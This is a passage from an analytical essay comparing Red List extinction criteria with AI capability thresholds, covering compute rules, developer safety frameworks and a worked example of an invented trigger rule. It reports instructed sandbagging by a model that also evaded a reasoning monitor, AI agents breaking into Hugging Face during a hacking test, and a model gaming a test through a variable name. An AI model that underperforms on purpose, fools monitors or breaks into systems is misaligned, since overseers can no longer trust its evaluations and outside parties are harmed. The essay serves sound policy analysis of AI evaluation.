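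The passenger pigeon study is more informative because it also covers the runs in which the bird survived. About two-thirds of those runs, or roughly 297,000, met the criteria for a threatened category soon after commercial hunting began. Extinction occurred in 21,297 runs, so there were about 14 apparent false alarms for every extinction.

Whether the flagged runs that survived were false alarms depends on how much risk the category is meant to indicate. About 6.7 percent of the flagged runs ended in extinction by 1900. Under criterion E, a species is Vulnerable if its extinction risk is 10 percent over 100 years, or about 4.6 percent over the 45 years from 1855. As a group, the flagged pigeons were therefore in slightly more danger than a Vulnerable listing requires. But many of the runs that ended in extinction spent decades as Critically Endangered, and if a large share of the surviving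 runs also reached that category, the listing overstated their risk. The 6.7 percent figure also depends on which versions of the model Stanton kept, and some of the surviving populations might have died out after 1900.

The harm done by a false alarm also matters. Stanton notes that many of the pigeons killed were wasted, because they spoiled before reaching market or hunters left them on the forest floor. Limits on the hunt could have prevented much of this waste at little cost to the trade. For a fishery that supports whole towns, 14 unnecessary closures for every extinction prevented would be much harder to justify.

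### Species with few data

The tests are least informative about species with sparse data, for which IUCN designed the criteria. The 18 pairs were birds and mammals, which biologists know better than most other groups. O'Grady and colleagues included only species with enough published data. The simulations gave the assessor perfect or nearly perfect information, and the frog study left out the errors biologists make when they count animals in the field.

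The limited evidence suggests that missing data delays warnings or prevents them. When the researchers in the frog study removed the criterion that gave the highest category, the frog dropped back to Least Concern in some projections for 2030 and 2050. In the projections for 2070 and 2090, it stayed threatened without that criterion because it also met others. Extra criteria therefore matter most early on, when there is still time to act and an assessor with little data is most likely to miss the danger.

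The criteria may work less well for plants. O'Grady and colleagues cite an earlier comparison for Australian plants in which the correlation between the Red List and Florida's system was only 0.13, compared with 0.64 in their own, mostly animal, sample. They think this is probably because both systems were originally designed with animals in mind. Florida's was designed only for animals, so the low figure may reflect its weaknesses more than IUCN's. But most threatened plants are listed under criterion B, which none of the retrospective tests examined on its own.

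## How AI capability thresholds are triggered now

The best-known AI threshold is based on *training compute*, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, each one addition or multiplication) used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act also provides other ways to classify a model as posing systemic risk, and developers' own safety frameworks rely mainly on tests of what a model can do. AI thresholds therefore already draw on several kinds of evidence, but most lack a published rule for combining it.

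### Compute thresholds in law

Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to meet this condition. The second is that the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. In either case, the developer has to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

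For its own decisions, the Commission uses the seven criteria in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. They are the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations, the model's reach in the European market, and its number of registered users. Only reach has a numerical threshold, with high impact presumed at 10,000 registered business users. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory text, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. A small model with alarming test results could therefore qualify, but its developer can't tell beforehand whether it will.

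When a developer notifies the Commission that its model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, it can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's particular characteristics mean it exceptionally poses none. The burden of proof is on the developer, much as it would be on a mining company if governments treated Data Deficient species as endangered. If the Commission has designated a model by its own decision, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with detailed new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The Red List requires a five-year wait before a species can move to a lower-risk category, though AI models also go out of date much faster than species do.

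California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later modifications. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. The law therefore uses compute to determine which models it covers, but lets each developer decide which abilities count as dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the Californian and European laws, uses "systemic" for the risks under either law.

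### What compute measures and what it misses

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, which is impossible with any test of the finished model. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it needs about 1.02 × 10²⁵ and passes it. The figure uses the same unit for every model, and a developer can't lower it by coaching the model to do badly on a test.

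However, models trained with a given amount of compute keep getting more capable. Suppose that each year better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given capability. A capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ three years later, an eighth of the threshold. The Red List adjusts its period for measuring decline to each species' generation length, but the compute threshold has no built-in adjustment, so the Commission has to amend it.

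Training compute also doesn't reflect how much time and help a model gets when people use it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model spent 29 hours attacking a web browser and could use up to 64 subagents, or helper processes. It might have failed with less time and no subagents, although its training compute would have been the same.

A single compute figure also cannot distinguish one danger from another. For example, Astra reached OpenAI's highest threshold for cyberattacks and the lower of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but neither threshold for AI self-improvement.

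By the Red List's standards, a conclusion drawn from compute about a model's dangerous abilities would be at best "suspected", the weakest grade of evidence, which IUCN accepts only under criterion A. That suggests using compute as an easy first filter for choosing which models to test closely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used a related measure this way. One trigger for a full assessment was a fourfold rise in *effective compute*, which adjusts for improvements in training methods.

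### How three developers set their thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares the safety frameworks of twelve developers. All of them use some form of capability threshold. The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in how much they leave to judgement.

OpenAI has two capability thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open up unprecedented new pathways. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies both levels to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

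OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines *High* and *Critical* in words for each kind of danger, without scores. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, noted that the framework did not describe the capability evaluations in any detail and had not yet specified the responses to Critical thresholds. The tests and their pass marks appear in each model's system card, so OpenAI can change them without changing the framework.

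Anthropic's 2025 policy was clearer about doubtful cases. If Anthropic could not show that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had passed it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each threshold led to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

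Anthropic has since moved away from this design. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments with version 3.0 in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, centres on Risk Reports, with procedures for outside review, and puts its notes on the ASLs in an appendix. A report on overall risk can take in more evidence than a fixed threshold can, but outsiders will find it harder to predict how the company will respond to a given test result.

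Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses *Critical Capability Levels*, at which a model could cause severe harm without further precautions. The company runs early-warning evaluations designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. Staff then make a holistic assessment, which includes identifying the risks, analysing the model's capabilities and deciding explicitly whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, so an inconclusive result doesn't necessarily leave the model unprotected.

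In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes them but calls the new governance section thin, and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. This objection applies to some extent to all three companies, because each writes its own thresholds and decides whether its own model has passed them.

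### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, which made the model harder to steal or misuse for weapons. The company had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had passed the weapons threshold. It said it could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model had passed the threshold.

The evidence came from several biological tests, including troubleshooting questions in virology and attempts to design DNA that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. In the most direct test, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only the internet and some with a version of Claude Opus 4 without safeguards. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, plans written with the internet alone scored 25 percent on average, while those written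 with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. Plans written with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, scored 42 percent, or 1.7 times the internet-only average. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under ordinary ASL-2 safeguards.

A novice with a good written plan for a weapon may still fail at the laboratory work, so the trial couldn't settle whether the model was past the threshold. But the rule only required Anthropic to ask whether it could still show that the model was below the threshold, and it could not. In Red List terms, the company took a low risk tolerance, and it had committed to doing so before it saw the results.

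### OpenAI's decision of August and September 2026

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

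On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. Without waiting for a final answer, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent (a program that takes actions by itself). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant amount of the paused work was still on hold on 18 August, and that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

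Some of the slowdown came from a separate two-week pause in certain training. OpenAI began that pause after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the separate pause makes it hard to say how much OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The company and Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had compared it with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

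| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit flaws in software like that used to contain AI models | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long, multi-step attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

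Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. OpenAI gave this result little weight because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

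None of these tests had a published pass mark. The most direct evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. In the browser test, Astra built a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the browser's normal defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took control of a well-defended operating system within 12 hours.

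Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Its testers saw successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's wording requires success against "many" hardened systems, and its own experts had shown this for one browser and one operating system. A stricter assessor could have said Astra had not yet met that condition. OpenAI based its decision on the most worrying evidence, as the Red List does with its five criteria, although no published rule required this.

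The company released Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the finding, with stronger safeguards and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities. It had also written the threshold, run most of the tests, designed the safeguards and judged them good enough. IUCN, by contrast, lets others decide how to respond to a listing.

### Four biology tests and no rule for adding them up

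OpenAI's reasoning about biological weapons is easier to compare with the Red List because its tests have numerical thresholds. The High level covers meaningful help to novices in creating known biological threats. OpenAI suspects that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so its four tests cover failed experiments and knowledge that people usually gain by working in a lab. It set three of the four thresholds near the 80th percentile of human experts' scores. The fourth, for tacit knowledge, is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

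| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra's training makes it refuse some dangerous questions, so its raw score can understate its capability. OpenAI corrects for this by counting every refusal as correct. Scored this way, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High.

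OpenAI has not published how many of the four tests a model must pass to be rated High. This made little difference for Astra, which passed three and would fall short only if all four were required. But OpenAI is considering retiring the tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because models may be too close to the top scores for these tests to be informative. Astra passed one of the two remaining tests and failed the other, so its rating would then depend entirely on whether OpenAI requires one pass or both.

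Astra did not reach the threshold on any of the four current tests for the Critical level, which concerns helping experts create new threats. On one test, predicting how well variants of a virus shell would package, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. These thresholds are preliminary. OpenAI introduced three of the tests with Astra and set their thresholds partly from a survey of 14 experts. It admits that setting them was difficult.

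Replacing tests this often makes it hard to compare successive models, whereas IUCN has kept the same thresholds since 2001. But OpenAI had good reasons for the change. It found that in one of the retired tests, some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from a variable name in the test software.

The self-improvement result is the hardest to check. Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments. OpenAI reports that this is below its High threshold, but the system card doesn't give the threshold.

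### Ranges, grades of evidence and undecided cases

The two scores for each biology test amount to a plausible range, though OpenAI does not call them that. For tacit knowledge, the range is 63 to 90 percent, which includes the threshold of 80 percent. OpenAI used the more worrying end, like a Red List assessor who lists a species in the highest threat category that the plausible range allows.

It could also have published a best estimate. The two scores imply that Astra answered 38 of the test's 60 questions correctly and refused or avoided 16, so it got 86 percent of the other 44 right. If it would have done as well on those 16, it was above the threshold, though perhaps not if they were the hardest questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refusals out of its scores. The choice of method alone can move a model across a threshold. IUCN solved this problem for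 geographic range by requiring one grid for every species.

This range covers only the uncertainty from refusals, but the thresholds are uncertain too. The threshold for unpublished protocols comes from 12 experts, so it depends on the scores of one or two people near the top of the group. OpenAI also warns that its evaluations give only a lower bound on ability, since a better setup might bring out more.

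A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy dropped from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this is not evidence that it held back in the real evaluations. But a low score from Astra is weaker evidence of safety than one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the published scores are adjusted for that.

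The developers distinguish between stronger and weaker evidence. OpenAI discounted ExploitBench because of possible contamination, and says that laboratory studies with real novices could overturn its finding on biology. But it has no fixed grades of evidence and no minimum grade for a finding. In its system card, an attack that experts watched succeed and a conclusion about novices drawn from multiple-choice questions each support the same kind of finding. Under the Red List's rules, the attack would count as "observed" and the conclusion about novices as "suspected" at best.

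"Cannot rule out" comes closest to an undecided status. Data Deficient usually leaves a species without legal protection, whereas Claude Opus 4 and Astra both got stronger safeguards while their developers were still unsure. That is the safer default when a mistake could do great harm. But the phrase is less precise than IUCN's category, which requires assessors to document why any criterion was inconclusive. Neither developer published a standard for how much doubt is enough or a deadline for resolving the question. OpenAI resolved it within a month, while Anthropic released its model with the question still open.

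### Proposals for shared indicators

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that developers could use to compare models and inform shared safety standards, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure is better. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI published some of its internal measurements, even though they could help competitors.

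Perplexity reflects improvements in training methods that a count of operations does not capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one of several such metrics. He quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

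Perplexity has some of the same gaps as compute, though. The proposal concerns the *base model*, before the later training that teaches it to reason and use tools, and a low perplexity doesn't show whether a model is better at biology or at hacking. Perplexity also depends on which text the model has to predict and how the software divides it into tokens. Developers would need to agree on both before comparing their results.

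A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of that post, developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. They would use perplexity and other tests to judge when a model had reached a threshold, and the first check would be whether people could still monitor the model well enough. OpenAI has not yet proposed a figure for the first threshold or said what evidence would pass the check.

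## Building an AI threshold on the same pattern

Suppose a regulator wants a trigger rule for one danger, an AI model that gives novices serious help in making a biological weapon. The rule below copies the Red List's design. Its limits and the test results for "Model M", the example further down, are all invented to show how such a rule would work. The limits are not proposals.

A species has a population size even if nobody has counted it. The help a model gives novices is harder to define, because it depends on who uses the model, with which tools, for how long and on what task. In other ways a model is easier to study than a rare species, because testers can copy it, repeat a test a thousand times and compare people who have it with people who don't.

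### Five criteria for one danger

| Criterion | A model meets it if | Minimum grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. Novice trial | Novices with the model complete harmless laboratory tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet | Estimated |
| B. Expert-scored plans | Outside experts give novices' written plans for harmless projects a median of at least 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 | Inferred |
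| C. Benchmarks | The model beats 90 percent of experts on at least three of four unpublished tests, and novices using it beat the average expert on at least two | Suspected |
| D. Similarity | The model does at least as well as one that has already met A or B, on at least eight of ten shared tests | Inferred |
| E. Direct risk estimate | Releasing the model without safeguards would raise the yearly likelihood of a human-caused outbreak by at least a third | Estimated |

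The grades work roughly as they do on the Red List. A trial result is "estimated", because testers calculate the effect on novices in general from a sample. A rating of a written plan is "inferred", because nobody carries the plan out. A benchmark score measures something other than help to novices, so a conclusion about novices drawn from it is only "suspected". C allows suspected evidence but requires a score much higher than an average expert's, just as IUCN accepts suspected declines only if they are steep. Evidence below the minimum grade doesn't count. For example, a trial of last year's model supports only a suspicion about this year's, so it can't meet A.

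Testers report each result as a best estimate with a plausible range. The regulator fixes the risk tolerance at 0.40, the more precautionary end of the band that IUCN recommends. On the simple scale used earlier for the lizards, that means going one-fifth of the way from the best estimate to the most worrying bound:

value used = best estimate + 0.2 × (most worrying bound − best estimate)

If this value reaches the limit, the model meets the criterion. If even the most worrying bound is below the limit, the model does not meet the criterion. Otherwise, the criterion remains undecided.

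A model that meets any criterion is *over* the threshold. It is *below* if it meets none of B, C and D, or if its whole range in a trial falls under the limit for A, provided in both cases that no other result suggests it is over. Every other model is *undecided*.

The rule's one departure from the Red List is that a trial under criterion A overrides B, C and D for one year if it puts the whole range under the limit. This is because the rule's four criteria all concern the same thing and A measures it most directly, whereas IUCN's criteria cover different routes to extinction. IUCN does something similar within its own criterion A, where adequate population counts take priority over habitat data.

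### What a trial with novices can settle

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. During the trial, they received training only in safety and how to use AI models.

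Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. With all the tasks pooled, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Under the invented rule, the value used would be 1.42 + 0.2 × (2.62 − 1.42) = 1.66. That is below the limit of 2, but the top of the range, 2.62, is above it, so A would stay open. News that a trial "found no effect" can therefore be misleading, since this trial could not rule out a doubling.

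A larger trial could put the whole 90 percent range under 2. If a model made no difference and the tasks were as hard as the three core ones, the trial would need about 360 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of doing so. About 100 in each group would be enough if a fifth of novices could complete the tasks unaided. Very easy tasks wouldn't work, because the success rate without a model would be too high to double. In the original trial, for example, 55 percent of the internet group succeeded at growing cells. The regulator would therefore have to set the difficulty of the tasks.

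### Written tests that fail together

Criteria B, C and D all depend on what models or their users write down, so all three can give the wrong result for the same model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that can be solved at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. The AI models were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial and would probably have met C, which would have put them over the threshold while A was still unresolved.

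Several things could explain the gap. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), scores can be too high because similar questions appeared in a model's training data or because its developer optimised it for the test, and success on written tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, states that its tests do not cover every ability that could matter in practice. METR (2026), in an essay on lessons from the laboratory trial, notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated even across different subjects, so a fifth or sixth benchmark may give a regulator very little new information.

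That is why the rule treats all its benchmarks as one criterion. But if each criterion misses half of the dangerous cases, as in the illustrative Red List example, five independent criteria together miss 3 percent. If B, C and D always miss the same dangerous cases, the rule effectively has three criteria and misses 12.5 percent. For a new model, with no trial and no risk estimate based on one, the rule effectively has one criterion and misses 50 percent. The objection that benchmarks err together therefore still applies until someone runs a trial.

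Expert scoring is only partly independent of the benchmarks, and it has its own problems. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. In a separate exercise, biologists used the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease, and graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from other biologists'. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model largely closed the gap in expertise, but the result would be the same if the graders couldn't tell good plans from very good ones. A comparison group working without the model would have helped show which explanation was right. B therefore needs such a group, and a dozen or more graders who don't know who wrote which plan.

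Criterion D resembles something Anthropic already does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and the company treats both as able to help people with basic training make known weapons. It treats Mythos 5.1 this way because that model is generally more capable than earlier ones, which Anthropic had "conservatively treated" as having the ability. The comparisons therefore rest on a precaution, and nobody has established that any model in the series has crossed the threshold. Criterion D requires comparison with a model that met A or B itself, so a model that only resembles an undecided one is also undecided.

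### Estimating the risk directly

Criterion E concerns the quantity that matters most but has the least evidence. Biologists can apply the Red List criteria to old data on species that later died out, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted epidemics. The closest record is of misuse that developers catch. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have contributed to biological weapons. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic described the cases in its misuse report as its most notable, not as typical misuse. Nobody can work out from five blocked users how often an attempt would succeed or how many others went unnoticed.

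Forecasts can partly fill the gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. If the likelihood rises as a fixed power of the benefit, that power is log 2 / log 5 = 0.43, and a doubling of novices' success corresponds to a rise of about 35 percent in the likelihood of an outbreak. The limits for A (a doubling of novices' success) and E (a rise of a third in that likelihood) are therefore roughly consistent with each other.

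However, METR reports that the result of the first trial surprised most of the experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Their forecasts of outbreaks are probably no more accurate. The forecasts moved closer together once everyone had seen the trial's result and one another's numbers, but they could still be wrong.

In defence of the rule, IUCN also chose its limits by consultation, and the test with 18 pairs of species came ten years later. Researchers can run a similar test for AI by checking how well benchmark scores predict trial results, but both are substitutes for evidence from real attacks. Without past catastrophes, no one can show how success in a trial relates to success in a real attack. That is a serious objection to any particular limit, but a weaker one to having a rule, because a developer who decides case by case has no more evidence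 to go on.

### Who chooses the tests

Small procedural details can change a score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes multiple-choice tests whose instructions showed a dollar sign before the place for the answer. Some models copied the sign, and the scoring software treated their answers as missing. Beam's developer removed the sign before scoring to avoid underestimating the models. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test, the score of Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider these differences meaningful, and under D the regulator should count scores that close as equal.

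Test results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that leading models came close to one of its thresholds when testers made little effort. With more effort, the models might have crossed it.

The regulator therefore has to fix the procedure before anyone tests a model. It specifies the tools, the time, the number of attempts and the scoring software, and requires a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. Any remaining refusals count as wrong answers for the lower bound and right answers for the upper bound. As with IUCN's grid, having everyone use the same procedure matters more than which one the regulator picks.

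At present developers make most of these choices, and they have a stake in the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 10 percent on defining its thresholds in numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 has not reached the company's higher biology threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have reached it. Anthropic had already called the same judgement "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for previous models.

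Outsiders do find problems when they can see the data. In May, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both reviews concern the automation of research, not biology, but the same kind of disagreement could arise over any threshold that a developer applies to itself.

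An outside body could choose the tests and limits in advance. That would address the complaint that developers choose the tests, which is a strong one against current practice. Some organisations are already able to run such tests. SecureBio, for example, follows published principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to its announcement, it also belongs to a group with a three-year contract from the European Commission, under which SecureBio will supply biology tests and measure how well people do on them.

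### A model with patchy results

Model M is about to go on sale. Its developer has paid for the written tests, but nobody has run a trial, and the forecasting panel won't produce a risk estimate without one. For the tests in C, the first four rows compare M with the 90th percentile of experts, and the next two compare novices using M with the average expert.

| Criterion | Limit | Best estimate (range) | Value used | Outcome |
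|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Novice trial | 2 times | None | None | No result |
| B. Expert-scored plans | 3 | 2 (1–3) | 2.2 | Open |
| C. Test 1 | 45% | 62% (58–66%) | 62.8% | Passed |
| C. Test 2 | 50% | 55% (51–60%) | 56.0% | Passed |
| C. Test 3 | 60% | 58% (52–71%) | 60.6% | Passed |
| C. Test 4 | 70% | 53% (48–57%) | 53.8% | Not passed |
| C. Novices with M, test 1 | 33% | 41% (36–47%) | 42.2% | Passed |
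| C. Novices with M, test 2 | 41% | 38% (31–46%) | 39.6% | Open |
| D. Similarity | 8 of 10 | 6 (5–7) | 6.2 | Not met |
| E. Direct risk estimate | +33% | None | None | No result |

M passes three of the four benchmarks, which satisfies the first half of C. It passes test 3 only because of the risk tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.49, which is still within IUCN's band, the value would be 58.3 percent and M would fail that test. The second half of C requires novices to beat the average expert on two tests. They do on the first, might on the second, and clearly do not on the other two, so C remains undecided.

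The most severe outcome in the table is "open", so M is undecided. A developer could have called M safe by asking only whether any criterion had put it over the threshold, or by treating the two missing results as negative.

Some months later, an outside laboratory runs a trial with 110 novices in each group. Twenty-two of those with only the internet complete the tasks, as do 46 of those with M. The ratio is 46/22 = 2.09, with a 90 percent range from about 1.45 to 3.01, and the value used is 2.27. M meets A and is over the threshold, even though it did not meet D.

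#### Compute alone, or a single benchmark

Suppose the developer trained M with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a rule based only on compute, with the European limit of 10²⁵, the developer would have no extra duties for M, whatever the trial showed. The developer could have applied this rule earlier and at almost no expense, but it would have misclassified M.

The result of a rule based on one benchmark would depend on which benchmark the regulator picked. M is over the limit on test 1 and well under it on test 4. Real models give equally mixed results. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology test, far above the expert average of 0.221. On a test of getting past DNA suppliers' screening, it met all the requirements for only one of ten targets. Even Anthropic's lower level of concern requires all ten. Anthropic considered the results together and concluded that the model might be over its threshold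 for known weapons.

A threshold based on a single benchmark is quick to apply and leaves little to argue about, but a developer who knows which benchmark it is has to influence only one score.

### Rules for an undecided model

On the Red List, a Data Deficient species usually gets the same treatment as a safe one. For an AI model, the regulator would have to write the consequences into the rule from the start. An undecided model would come with these duties:

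- The developer pays for the missing evidence, and an outside evaluator gathers it.
- The evaluator has 30 days to finish any missing work on B, C and D, and six months to report a trial.
- In the meantime, the model has the same safeguards as one that is over the threshold, and the developer may not publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).
- If a deadline passes without a result, or the result leaves the model undecided, the model counts as over until new evidence puts it below.

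A developer could try to avoid all this by never starting the tests. To prevent that, any untested model above a compute limit low enough to include M would count as undecided from the day anyone first uses it.

METR proposes running trials about every six months, with several models in each, since most of the costs are fixed and an extra model adds little. That schedule is ambitious. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after a team of four had spent more than a year on the project. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for one well-known biology benchmark. METR thinks the main shortage is of people who can run such trials well.

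METR would accept slightly more risk in the meantime. If misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards later, a few months of higher risk may be tolerable. That reasoning doesn't apply to published weights, which nobody can recall. The invented rule is stricter because its safeguards also have to give developers a reason to test.

#### Why the status must cost something

Suppose safeguards cost a developer $20 million, testing costs $2 million, and there is a 60 percent chance that tests would put the model over the threshold. The table gives the developer's expected cost:

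| | Test the model | Don't test it |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided models need no safeguards | 2 + 0.6 × 20 = $14 million | $0 |
| Undecided models need full safeguards | 2 + 0.6 × 20 = $14 million | $20 million |

In the first case, a developer who cares only about money will never test. It would also prefer vague tests to precise ones, since a wide range keeps the model undecided. In the second case, testing pays whenever

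cost of testing < (1 − chance of being over) × cost of safeguards

If there is a 95 percent chance that the model is over the threshold, testing would cost $21 million in total, and the developer would do better to accept the safeguards and skip the tests. That is safe enough for the public, but then nobody finds out what the model can do. Anthropic's system card describes a similar practice. When safeguards are already in place, the company may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it sometimes omits trials for models that don't advance the frontier.

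If every developer did the same, there would soon be no model that had actually met A or B, and so nothing to compare new models with under D. The regulator could prevent this by including the most capable models in every six-monthly trial, whatever their status, and charging all developers a share of the cost.

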